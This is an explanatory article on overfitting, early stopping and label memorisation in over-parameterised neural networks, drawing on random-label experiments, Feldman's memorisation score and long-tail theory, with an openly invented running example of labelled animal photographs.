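# Memorisation, generalisation and early stopping in over-parameterised neural networks

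## What overfitting and early stopping mean

A model overfits when it matches its training examples more closely than it matches the population they came from. Early stopping, a common remedy in neural networks, means keeping the model from a point before training has converged, usually the point where it scored best on examples held out of training. The practice developed with small networks. Today's networks can often fit any set of labels, wrong ones included, and still predict well on new data, so it is less clear what overfitting is and when stopping helps.

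### How a classifier trains

A classifier takes an input and assigns it to one of a fixed set of categories. Suppose someone has 1,000 photographs, each showing a cat, a chicken or a dog, and each with a label, the category that an annotator wrote down for it. The annotators made 50 mistakes. Those 50 labels are label noise, a term that also covers labels nobody could predict from the input, such as whether a particular patient will survive the year. (The example is invented, and so are its error rates below.)

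A neural network computes one score per category for each photograph. The scores depend on the network's parameters, which are numbers, often millions of them, that are adjusted during training. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In the *Softmax Regression* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog become probabilities of 21%, 69% and 10%, so the network predicts chicken.

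A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the labelled category. If the label on that photograph is chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the label is dog, the loss is −log 0.10, or about 2.30. The loss grows without limit as the probability on the label approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

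Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent. The computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. For the chicken photograph, the step raises the chicken score and lowers the other two, each in proportion to the probability the network wrongly gave it. In practice each step uses a small batch of examples, and one pass through all 1,000 photographs is called an epoch.

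Most people care about the error, meaning the share of wrong predictions, but gradient descent cannot use it directly. A tiny change in the parameters usually changes no prediction, so the error's slope is usually zero. Cross-entropy has a slope even after every prediction is right. A network that already has all 1,000 labels right can still lower its training loss by scaling up its scores, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing any prediction.

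### Training, validation and test sets

Low error on the 1,000 photographs proves very little. A lookup table that stored every photograph with its label would have a training error of zero, and on a new photograph it could only guess, which with three equally common animals means being wrong two times in three. So the practitioner needs labelled examples that played no part in training, and needs them for two separate jobs:

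- The training set is the data that gradient descent uses to adjust the parameters.
- The validation set is labelled data held out of training and used to choose when to stop, along with other settings such as the size of the network.
- The test set is for measuring the finished model, ideally once.

Validation and test data have to be different because choosing a model by its score on a dataset biases that score. If someone evaluates a model after each of 100 epochs on the same photographs and keeps the best result, that score will be a bit too high because part of it is luck. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* warns that test data can reveal overfitting to the training set, but no data is left to reveal overfitting to the test set. In practice, researchers don't always keep the two kinds of data separate. The textbook's own experiments report validation accuracy because they lack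 true test sets, and *Forget Me Not* (2025), a study of examples that networks learn and later lose, uses "validation" and "test" interchangeably. A published "test accuracy at the best epoch" is therefore often slightly inflated.

Even an untouched test set gives only an estimate of the true error rate. The standard error of that estimate is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$ for $n$ test examples. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* calculates that it takes about 2,500 examples to reduce one standard error to one percentage point, and 10,000 to reduce two standard errors to the same size. Suppose the owner of the cat, chicken and dog photographs sets aside another 500 for validation and 500 for testing, and checks those labels by hand. A measured test error near 10% would then have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. These calculations assume that future photographs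 come from the same source as the held-out ones.

### The classical picture

Textbooks draw two curves against training time. The training error falls steadily. The validation error falls too, reaches a bottom and then rises. The invented network might go like this:

| Epoch | Training error | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 22% |
| 20 | 6% | 8% |
| 100 | 0% | 11% |

At epoch 20 the network's predictions differ from 60 of the training labels. Most of those labels belong to the mislabelled photographs, for which it still predicts the true animal. By epoch 100 it has fitted all 1,000 labels, including the 50 wrong ones, and it now misclassifies some new photographs that resemble the mislabelled ones. The classical advice is to keep the checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) from epoch 20.

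Statisticians have long drawn a similar U-shaped curve with model complexity on the horizontal axis instead of training time. A model that is too simple underfits, meaning that it misses the pattern and does badly on both the training data and new data. A very flexible model fits chance features of the sample. For example, a polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points can pass through every point and swing wildly between them. Early stopping treats training time as a setting to tune, like model complexity, and conveniently a single run passes through all its values.

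Neural network researchers took up the practice at the end of the 1980s. In *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, Morgan and Bourlard (1989) trained small networks to sort 64 noisy points into 16 classes and tested them during training on a second noisy copy of the points. Their largest network had ten times as many weights as the data had numbers. Between 5,000 and 10,000 passes, its accuracy rose from 47.2% to 91.1% on the training points but fell from 40.5% to 28.1% on the new ones.

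In a companion experiment on German speech, Morgan and Bourlard stopped training when performance on held-out data no longer improved. A network with 200 hidden units then scored only 3.1 points below one with 20, and they concluded that monitoring held-out data made the choice of network size much less delicate. They also tried a three-way split, using "test" for the data that guided training and "validation" for the independent check, the reverse of today's usage.

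Dodier (1995), in *Geometry of Early Stopping in Linear Networks*, described early stopping as fairly recent and listed Morgan and Bourlard's paper among the earliest references on it. Dodier proved that, for linear models, the most probable stopping point is the correct one whatever the size of the validation set. With small validation sets, however, the actual stopping points scatter around it. In a simulation with one fixed training run and 1,000 different validation sets of 20 examples each, 701 sets stopped training partway, 288 showed rising error from the start, and 11 never triggered a stop.

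Real curves are also bumpier than the drawing. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* (1998) describes the basic recipe, which is to check the validation error every few epochs, stop as soon as it is higher than at the previous check, and keep the weights from that previous check. The paper also shows a real curve with 16 local minima before serious overfitting begins at about epoch 400. The best minimum comes at epoch 205, long after the basic recipe would have stopped training, so practical stopping rules need to tolerate some temporary rises in the error.

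### Why large networks are a puzzle

At epoch 100, the photograph network interpolates its training data, meaning that it fits every training example exactly, including those with noisy labels. It can do this because it is over-parameterised: it has enough adjustable parameters to fit any labelling of its training set. Experiments with randomly assigned labels showed that standard image networks have this capacity. On the classical account, such a network is at the far right of the U and should predict poorly. In the invented example, it is wrong on 11% of new photographs, which is worse than 8% but far below the lookup table's 67%.

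Real networks behave similarly. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*, they can typically fit every training example, even in datasets of millions, and adding layers or training for more epochs after that often lowers the error on new data. Zero training error is therefore not enough to tell whether a model will work well on new data.

A nearest-neighbour classifier is a much simpler method that also fits everything. It gives each new photograph the label of the most similar training photograph. It reproduces all 1,000 training labels, so its training error is zero. Each wrong label affects only the new photographs closest to it. If similar photographs show the same animal and the 50 mistakes are scattered at random, about one new photograph in twenty gets a wrong label. Theorists call overfitting "tempered" when, as here, it clearly increases error but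 leaves predictions roughly right, "benign" when fitting noisy labels exactly barely increases error, and "catastrophic" when it ruins the predictions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) illustrates this range with three fitted curves.

How deep the puzzle goes is in dispute. Older guarantees of generalisation depend on everything a model *could* fit, and for a model that could fit any labelling they promise nothing. The textbook accordingly treats the success of large networks as a massive open question. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disagrees. Other long-established guarantees depend on the particular solution that training finds, and for error rates one of them comes to

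$$E_{\text{new}} \le E_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $E_{\text{new}}$ is the solution's expected error on new data, $E_{\text{train}}$ its training error, $n$ the number of training examples and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. The solution takes $b$ bits to describe in a code fixed before anyone looks at the data, so a shorter description gives a tighter guarantee.

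In the invented example, listing which 50 labels are wrong, and which wrong animal each one names, takes about 330 bits, while listing 1,000 random labels takes about 1,585. With $\delta$ at 5%, the square-root term is 0.34 for the 50 exceptions, before counting the bits for the general pattern. For the random labels it is 0.74, which is worse than guessing, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. The bound is loose, but it distinguishes a mostly regular solution from pure memorisation.

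Wilson also reproduces the supposedly strange behaviour without a neural network. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, perfectly fits noisy labels on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs in ten classes) and still generalises reasonably well. This is a good argument that interpolation need not be alarming, but it is little help in choosing between epoch 20 and epoch 100. Held-out data remain the main tool for that choice.

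### Three observations that share one name

People say "overfitting" about a generalisation gap, about rising test error, and about rising test loss while accuracy holds. They call for different responses.

The **generalisation gap** is the difference between error on new data and error on training data. Strictly, "new data" means the whole population, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) cautions against confusing error on the population with error on a test set, which only estimates it. A gap alone is a poor reason to stop training. In the table above, the gap is 2 points at epoch 5 and 11 points at epoch 100, yet the later network makes half as many mistakes on new photographs. Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli (2022) point out in *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* that there is no agreed size at which a gap becomes overfitting. They put the belief that a training loss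 of zero proves overfitting high on their list of students' misconceptions.

In the textbook sense, overfitting means **rising test error**, where accuracy on new data falls as training accuracy rises. Between epochs 20 and 100, the invented network's mistakes on the 500 validation photographs increase from 40 to 55. Early stopping at epoch 20 avoids those 15 additional mistakes.

**Rising test loss with steady accuracy** is a different effect, though the two are easy to confuse. In a variant of the example, the network gets 10% of the validation photographs wrong at both epoch 20 and epoch 100. At epoch 20 it assigns the true animal a probability of 0.9 when it is right and 0.1 when it is wrong, for an average loss of 0.33. At epoch 100 those probabilities are 0.99 and 0.001, and the average loss is 0.70. The loss more than doubles while the number of mistakes stays the same, because the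 network has become far more confident in the mistakes it was already making.

In a CIFAR-10 run in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), validation loss reached its minimum around epochs 4 to 6 and then rose to 1.1255, while accuracy fell only from 74.77% at epoch 6 to 73.60% at epoch 9. Accuracy can even improve while the loss gets worse. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), language models with rising validation loss kept getting better at multiple-choice questions. Those scores depend only on whether the right option has a lower loss than the wrong ones, and the gap in loss between them kept widening even though the loss on all the options rose.

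Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli advise judging overfitting by losses alone. This suits someone who will use the model's probabilities, for example to decide which photographs to send to a human checker. But someone who needs only the predicted animal could discard a more accurate model by following this advice.

### The decisions a practitioner faces

With the photographs in hand and a network large enough to fit them all, the choices come roughly in this order:

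1. Decide what counts as success, predictions or probabilities, and set aside validation and test data before training begins.
2. Find out how far the network is memorising individual labels, as opposed to predicting them from patterns that many photographs share.
3. Judge whether that memorisation does harm. Fitting a wrong label may hurt, while fitting the correct label of a very unusual cat may help with the next unusual cat.
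4. If it does harm, consider whether anything can remove it without losing accuracy.
5. Estimate whether stopping early is worth the trouble. With clean labels and clearly distinct classes the gain is usually small.
6. Choose a rule: which quantity to watch, how often, and how long to wait after the last improvement.
7. Work out what to do if the validation labels are no better than the training labels. Had nobody checked the 500 validation photographs, annotators with the same error rate would have mislabelled about 25 of them.
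8. Decide whether to correct overconfident probabilities after training or to let them influence the stopping point.

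## Measuring how much a network has memorised

A network with zero training error may have predicted most labels from patterns that many photographs share and memorised only the unusual ones, or it may have memorised all 1,000. Researchers have two main ways to investigate this. They can retrain the network on random labels to measure how much it is able to memorise, or retrain it without a particular example and check whether its prediction for that example changes, which shows whether it had memorised that label.

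### Training on random labels

A random label has no connection with its image, so a network can fit it only by memorising it. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, used this fact to test standard image networks. They gave each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 a class drawn at random from the ten, kept those labels fixed, and trained with the same settings as for the true labels. They also switched off regularisation, the general name for techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. (One such technique is weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero.)

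| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

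Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. All four networks fitted more than 99% of the random labels, but each was right on only about one in ten new images, which is chance level. Fitting the random labels took longer only by a small constant factor and needed no change to the learning rate schedule.

Zhang and colleagues also scrambled the pixels of each image in a different order and, in another experiment, replaced the images with pure noise. The networks still fitted every training example, and they started to converge sooner than with random labels on real photographs. The researchers suggest that this is because noise images lie further apart than photographs of similar things, which makes it easier to give each one its own label.

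Practitioners' data is closer to the intermediate cases, in which only some labels are wrong. When Zhang and colleagues randomised some of the labels, the Inception network still reached zero training error at every noise level, and its test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. So a single network can both learn the pattern in the good labels and memorise the bad ones.

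The test also works on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories. A full-size Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels without any tuning, and still fitted 91.18% with weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training). On CIFAR-10 with weight decay, the small Inception still fitted 100% of random labels, though AlexNet failed to converge. Ordinary regularisation therefore does not reliably remove a network's capacity to memorise.

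These results measure how much a network can memorise. The small Inception could memorise 50,000 random labels, but when trained on the true labels it classified almost 86% of new images correctly, which it could not have done by storing images one at a time. The random-label test cannot show how much the network memorised when trained on the true labels, or which images it memorised.

### Two layers are enough

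How big does a network have to be to fit arbitrary labels? Zhang and colleagues proved that for $n$ different inputs, each a list of $d$ numbers, a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can produce any $n$ outputs. The network is

$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(\langle a, x \rangle - b_j,\ 0).$$

Here $\langle a, x \rangle$ is a weighted sum of the $d$ numbers in the input. Each of the $n$ units outputs zero until this sum passes the unit's threshold $b_j$, and then rises in a straight line. There are $d$ weights in $a$, $n$ thresholds and $n$ output weights $w_j$. The proof chooses them in three steps:

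1. Choose $a$ so that the weighted sum is different for every training input. This is possible because the inputs are all different. Number the inputs in order of their sums, $z_1 < z_2 < \dots < z_n$.
2. Put one threshold just below each sum, so that $b_1 < z_1 < b_2 < z_2 < \dots < b_n < z_n$. On the first input only unit 1 is active, on the second only units 1 and 2, and so on.
3. Choose $w_1$ to get the first output right. Then choose $w_2$ to get the second right, given $w_1$, and carry on to the end. Each step has a solution because every unit is above zero on its own input, and no later choice disturbs an earlier output.

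Suppose three inputs have sums 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the desired outputs are 1, 0 and 1. The steps give weights of 2, −6 and 10. The network is exactly right at all three inputs, but its output is 2 halfway between the first two and −2 halfway between the last two. The classical picture predicts such wild swings for models that fit everything.

For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels and three colour channels, $2n + d$ is 102,352. The small Inception has about sixteen times as many parameters. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, but experiments show that gradient descent can find weights that fit random labels.

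Later constructions need only on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ weights, up to logarithmic factors, if the inputs keep some minimum distance apart and the labels come from a finite list. Vardi and colleagues achieved this in 2022 with narrow, deep networks, and Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, extended it to a range of widths and depths. Their network packs the labels of a block of examples into one long binary number, stores that number in its weights, and extracts the digits it needs. Arbitrary real-valued outputs still require on the order of $n$ weights. A parameter count is therefore only a rough guide to how much a network can memorise, since one weight can hold many labels if it has enough digits.

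### Why capacity bounds become useless

The random-label test also shows why the older guarantees, which depend on everything a model could fit, fail. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain how such guarantees are meant to work. If the set of classifiers a learning method could return is limited enough, then with enough data the training error is close to the true error for all of them at once, so the guarantee holds whichever one the method picks.

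Rademacher complexity measures how limited the collection is, and it does so with random labels. For two classes written as +1 and −1, it is

$$\mathcal{R} = \underset{\sigma}{\text{average}}\ \max_{h}\ \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \sigma_2 h(x_2) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n},$$

where $h$ ranges over the collection of classifiers and each $\sigma_i$ is a coin flip, +1 or −1. In words: flip a coin for every training input, find the classifier that agrees best with the flips, and subtract its share of mismatches from its share of matches. Then average over many rounds of flipping. A collection with just one classifier scores 0. If the best member typically matches 60% of the flips, the complexity is 0.2. If some member can always match all of them, it is 1.

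The corresponding guarantee, as Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, write it out, holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$E_{\text{new}} \le E_{\text{train}} + \mathcal{R} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 50,000 examples and $\delta$ at 5%, the last term is 0.018. A network that fits random labels perfectly has a complexity of about 1, so even with zero training error the bound on its test error is 101.8%, which rules out no possible error rate. (CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but the same reasoning applies to two-class versions of it.) The bound is the same for true and random labels, although the small Inception's test error was about 14% with true labels and about 90% with random ones.

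*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that ordinary gradient descent found the networks that fit random labels, so training is not limited to a small, simple part of what the architecture can represent. The text concludes that bounds based only on the architecture are too weak, not that networks cannot generalise. The solution-specific guarantees that Wilson favours can be informative even for models with billions of parameters, provided the model has an initial bias towards some solutions over others.

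### Random labels on the side

Becker and colleagues use random labels to measure memorisation while the network trains on the true ones. They attach a small extra layer near the network's output and train that layer to predict a fixed random label for each image from the network's internal features. The main network receives no training signal from this task. If the extra layer succeeds, the features must carry details that single out individual images.

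On ImageNet, with a vision transformer (an image network built from the same kind of blocks as language models), the extra layer eventually predicted about 70% of its random labels. Its accuracy began to rise shortly before training and test accuracy diverged at around epoch 20. As a control, Becker and colleagues froze the main network at different epochs and trained a fresh extra layer each time. The layer failed to learn the random labels when the main network was untrained, so it was not memorising them by itself. A layer that is too small gives low readings on a large dataset, so readings are comparable only between runs that use the same layer size.

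An even simpler check is to plant some wrong labels on purpose and watch the training accuracy on them. Becker and colleagues varied the regularisation in an ImageNet run with 10% wrong labels, and found that this accuracy and the extra layer's accuracy rose and fell together. Planted labels measure memorisation more directly, but they damage the training data a little, and someone with only 1,000 photographs may not want to mislabel 50 more.

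### A score for each example

To find out whether a network memorised a particular label, one can ask what would have happened without it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this into a definition. For a training procedure $A$, a training set $S$ and its example number $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the memorisation score is

$$\text{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i].$$

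$S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without that example, and $h$ is the trained network. The probabilities are over the chance elements of training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Three invented photographs show how it works:

| Photograph | Its label | Networks predicting that label when trained with it | When trained without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | cat | 100% | 99% | 0.01 |
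| Hairless cat | cat | 99% | 35% | 0.64 |
| Ordinary cat, mislabelled | dog | 98% | 2% | 0.96 |

The networks can learn to predict the ordinary cat's label from photographs of other cats. They predict the hairless cat's label mainly because they were trained on that photograph, and the mislabelled cat's label almost entirely for that reason. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.5. That rule would count the labels of both unusual photographs as memorised, although one is correct and the other is wrong. The score does not measure whether memorising a label helps with new photographs.

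The average score is closely tied to the generalisation gap. Averaged over all the examples, the first probability in the formula is just the training accuracy. In the second, the network never saw example $i$, so for that network it is a fresh test example, and the average is the test accuracy of a network trained on $n - 1$ examples. Taking the expectation over training sets drawn from the same source,

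$$\text{expected average score} = \text{expected test error with } n-1 \text{ examples} - \text{expected training error with } n.$$

Adding or removing one training example hardly changes the test error, so in practice the average memorisation score is the generalisation gap. (Feldman's lemma as printed swaps the training and test errors.) For the small Inception, the gap was about 14 points on true labels and 90 on random ones, which puts the average scores near 0.14 and 0.90. With ten equally likely classes, 0.90 is the highest possible average on random labels, because a network that has never seen an example's label still guesses it correctly one time in ten.

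This lets a practitioner estimate the average with almost no extra work, but the test examples must come from the same source as the training examples, including its label mistakes. In the running example, the 500 validation photographs have hand-checked labels, while 5% of the training labels are wrong. At epoch 100 the network misclassifies 11% of the validation photographs. If its errors are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes, it would disagree with about 15% of unchecked labels. Training error is zero, so the average score is about 0.15. At epoch 20 the same calculation gives a disagreement of 12.4%, and subtracting the training error of 6% leaves an average score of about 0.06. The score therefore depends on the whole training procedure, including when it stops, and here it more than doubles between epochs 20 and 100.

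### Estimating the score

The average doesn't identify the memorised examples, and finding them directly from the definition is very expensive. It means retraining many times without example 1, then many times without example 2, and so on. For 50,000 examples and a standard deviation below 0.1, that would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided this by leaving out many examples at once:

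1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a network on it. Repeat this $t$ times with new random subsets.
2. For each example, split the $t$ networks into those that saw it and those that did not.
3. Subtract the share of networks predicting its label in the second group from the share in the first.

Every network now contributes to the estimate for every example. With 2,000 networks, about 1,400 will have been trained on the hairless cat and 600 will not. If 1,386 of the 1,400 predict "cat", and 210 of the 600 do, the estimate is 0.99 − 0.35 = 0.64.

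Feldman and Zhang also bounded the error. Let $p$ be the smaller of the two shares, the share of examples kept or the share left out, which here is 0.3. The expected squared error is at most

$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}.$$

With $t = 2{,}000$ the terms are 1/600, 1/1,400 and a number too small to matter. Their sum is 0.00238, whose square root is 0.049, so the standard deviation is at most about 0.05. The real error is smaller, because the bound allows for a less efficient version of the procedure and does not account for the average varying less when the networks nearly always agree. For the hairless cat, the usual formula for the difference between two proportions gives about 0.02.

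The choice of 70% is a compromise. Larger subsets would be closer to the full training set but would leave fewer networks that did not see a given example. The estimates are averages for training sets 70% as large as the real one, and they will tend to be somewhat high because networks trained on less data are worse at predicting labels they haven't seen. On CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), Feldman and Zhang's networks reached 72.3% test accuracy when trained on the subsets and about 76% when trained on the full set.

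The memorisation estimates came from 4,000 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 trained on ImageNet. About 32% of the ImageNet training examples had estimates of 0.3 or more, and 18,099 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-100 had estimates above 0.25. Memorisation was much lower in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples per class. The images with high estimates were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. The estimates were reasonably stable. A second set of runs with the same architecture gave nearly the same memorised examples, and other architectures gave similar ones, especially when their accuracy was similar.

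At the speeds Feldman and Zhang report, training the CIFAR-100 networks would have taken around 16,000 hours on a single graphics processor, so they looked for a faster method. They trained one network on the full dataset and then retrained only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 examples with scores above 0.25, whereas training every network in full found 18,099. The faster method failed because the lower layers had already learned from every example, including those meant to be left out.

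Other shortcuts have also performed poorly. Influence functions avoid retraining by using the slopes and curvature of the loss to estimate the effect of removing an example. In their survey *SoK*, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) report that these estimates correlate poorly with true leave-one-out values in deep networks, and they recommend retraining whenever there is enough computing power. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) tested a measure of how far an example's internal features lie from the typical ones and found that it approximated the score poorly.

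Retraining is much more practical with 1,000 photographs than with ImageNet. With 200 networks, the same formula for two proportions gives a standard deviation of at most about 0.08. That is accurate enough to tell the hairless cat from an ordinary one and to list suspicious labels for someone to check by hand.

### Near-duplicates

If two almost identical photographs carry the same wrong label, a network trained without one of them still learns the mistake from the other. Both leave-one-out scores are therefore close to zero, even though the network has memorised the pair. Subsampling reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When one photograph is left out, the other is still in the training subset about 70% of the time, so both get a score of about 0.3. In a dataset with repeated images, it is therefore better to search for duplicates before looking for wrong labels.

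Usynin and colleagues cite an argument that this makes the score well suited to finding rare examples, which is what most people want it for. Becker and colleagues see this as a sign that the score measures whether the rest of the dataset predicts the label, rather than memorisation. On CIFAR-100, the scores had a correlation of only 0.08 with their own measure, the extra layer's accuracy on each image averaged over 50 runs. Their measure was stable, with a correlation of about 0.9 between repeated estimates.

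The two results are compatible, because a network's features can carry details that identify an ordinary cat even when its classification as a cat does not depend on them. The extra layer detects these details, while Feldman's score measures how much the classification relies on them. The score is more useful to someone worried about wrong labels, because a network usually cannot predict a wrong label without such details.

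### What memorising networks do with new images

Zhang and colleagues' networks scored about 10% on new images after training on random labels, but several behaviours would produce that score. The networks might spread their probabilities evenly across the classes. They might all follow the same rule, such as copying the label of the most similar training image. Or each network might give its own arbitrary answers.

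Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the same random labels, changing only the starting parameters. They measured disagreement as the entropy (uncertainty) of the average of the 20 predicted distributions, minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two networks each give 50% to cat and 50% to dog, their predictions are uncertain but the disagreement is zero. If one gives 100% to cat and the other 100% to dog, the disagreement is one bit, the maximum for two networks.

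By the end of training, the 20 networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, they grew more confident as training went on but also disagreed more. Across different starting parameters, the predicted class for a new image was spread evenly over the ten classes. This rules out a fixed rule such as copying the nearest training image by some shared measure of similarity, because the networks would then have agreed. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed little. With random pixels in place of photographs, the networks disagreed about as much as 20 independent guessers would. With real photographs and random labels, they disagreed somewhat less than that, so their answers were not completely unrelated.

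Confidence is therefore no evidence that a network has learned a pattern. Disagreement between separately trained networks is more informative and can be measured without labels. However, it gives no memorisation score for individual training examples, and Attri and Guth studied only labels that were all true or all random, not the mixture most practitioners have.

They also asked whether a network memorises each example separately. If it did, the number of times it has to see an example before fitting it should not depend on how many unrelated examples are in the training set. In fact the number fell as the dataset grew. With batch size and learning rate fixed, the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy on $n$ examples followed

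$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n},$$

with $a$ about 34.7 for random labels and 10.3 for true ones, and $b$ between 72,000 and 78,000 in both cases. For random labels that works out at roughly 59 presentations per example with 3,125 images and 36 with 50,000. Multiplying the formula by $n$ gives the total number of presentations, $an + b$, which looks like a start-up cost of about 75,000 presentations plus a constant amount for each example.

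The same effect appeared with random pixels when the batch size was fixed, so the effect does not depend on structure that natural images share. When Attri and Guth raised the batch size and learning rate along with the dataset size, the advantage remained for random labels but disappeared for the larger random-pixel sets. They do not know the mechanism. They ran each setting only once and offer the formula as a compact description of their measurements, not a general law.

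## When memorising labels helps and when it harms

In the running example, the hairless cat and the ordinary cat labelled "dog" both have high memorisation scores. Memorising the hairless cat's label helps the network classify other hairless cats, but memorising the "dog" label may cause it to misclassify ordinary cats. Whether memorising a label helps or harms depends mostly on how many other training examples are of the same kind.

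### The long-tail argument

Feldman argues that on many realistic datasets a learner must memorise labels to get close to the best possible test error, and that some of those labels will turn out to be useless. The argument has five steps:

1. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, cover many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few of these groups are common and a great many are rare, which is what "long tail" means.
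2. In a sample of $n$ examples, many groups therefore appear exactly once.
3. A learner often cannot work out the label of a rare group from the other groups. After memorising one example, it can usually label the rest of that group.
4. If the group makes up about $1/n$ of the population, memorising its one example improves accuracy by about $1/n$. If the example is an outlier, from a group so rare that another member may never turn up, memorising it gains almost nothing.
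5. A single example does not reveal how common its group is. A learner that refuses to memorise outliers therefore loses the useful cases as well.

A population that Feldman describes illustrates the last step. Half of it is made up of $n/2$ kinds of item, each with frequency $1/n$, and the other half of $n^2/2$ kinds, each with frequency $1/n^2$. In a sample of $n$, about $0.18n$ kinds from the first half and $0.50n$ from the second appear exactly once. A kind that appears once therefore has about a 27% chance of being from the first half, where the useful kinds are, and nothing in the sample can improve that estimate. Someone who knew the true frequencies could ignore the 73% from the second half and lose at most $1/n$ in accuracy.

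This model treats each kind as a single item that can recur, but real photographs almost never recur exactly. Feldman therefore extends it by assuming that a prediction on one member of a group tends to carry over to the others. Nearest-neighbour classifiers behave this way, and so do linear classifiers in high dimensions when the groups are different enough. The assumption is plausible but unproved for deep networks. Without a link of this kind, memorising a label could neither help nor harm predictions on new photographs.

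### What it costs not to memorise

For correctly labelled data, Feldman proved that

$$\text{expected error} \ge \text{best achievable error} + \tau_1 \times m_1.$$

Here $m_1$ is the expected number of examples that appear once in the sample and that the trained model still gets wrong. The best achievable error is the lowest that any learner could reach without knowing how common each kind is. The price per example, $\tau_1$, is the average frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once:

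$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ is proportional to the chance that such a kind appears once in $n$ draws. The full theorem adds similar terms for kinds that appear twice, three times and so on.

Feldman works through a Zipf distribution, the standard example of a long tail, in which the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 samples:

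- About 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind.
- The price $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. The rarest kind of all has a frequency of only $0.09/n$, so a typical one-off is a good deal more common than the worst case.
- Suppose there are ten equally common classes and a learner guesses on the one-offs instead of memorising them. It gets 90% of them wrong, and its excess error is at least $0.17 \times 0.47 \times 0.9$, or about 7 percentage points.

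Even the best learner has an error of about 15%, because about 17% of new examples belong to kinds that never appeared in the sample, and it has to guess their labels. A learner that does not memorise has an error of about 22%. With two classes, guesses are right half the time, so the best learner's error is 8.5% and not memorising adds 4 points.

How much error a model adds by ignoring the one-offs depends on how much of the population consists of kinds with frequencies near $1/n$. If every kind is either common or far rarer than that, ignoring the one-offs adds almost no error, even when the sample is full of them. The argument also applies only when the labels of the one-offs cannot be predicted from the rest of the data.

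Guarantees based on a model's capacity lead to the opposite conclusion, that the model should memorise none of the one-offs' labels. These guarantees ignore the frequencies, so they have to hold even if every one-off is a worthless outlier.

### When memorising a wrong label does harm

Feldman extends the bound to noisy labels by multiplying the extra error from each unfitted one-off by a margin, which is the probability that its label is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative. Suppose the annotators in the running example are wrong 5% of the time and choose either wrong animal equally often. If the other photographs give no information about the hairless cat, its label has a 95% chance of being right, and each alternative has a 2.5% chance. The margin is 92.5 points, so the learner should memorise the label, even though one in twenty such labels will be wrong and it can't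 identify which.

The ordinary cat labelled "dog" is different, because the training set contains hundreds of similar cats, nearly all labelled "cat". "Cat" is therefore the more probable answer for this photograph, despite its label. Memorising "dog" has no benefit and may make the network mislabel similar cats.

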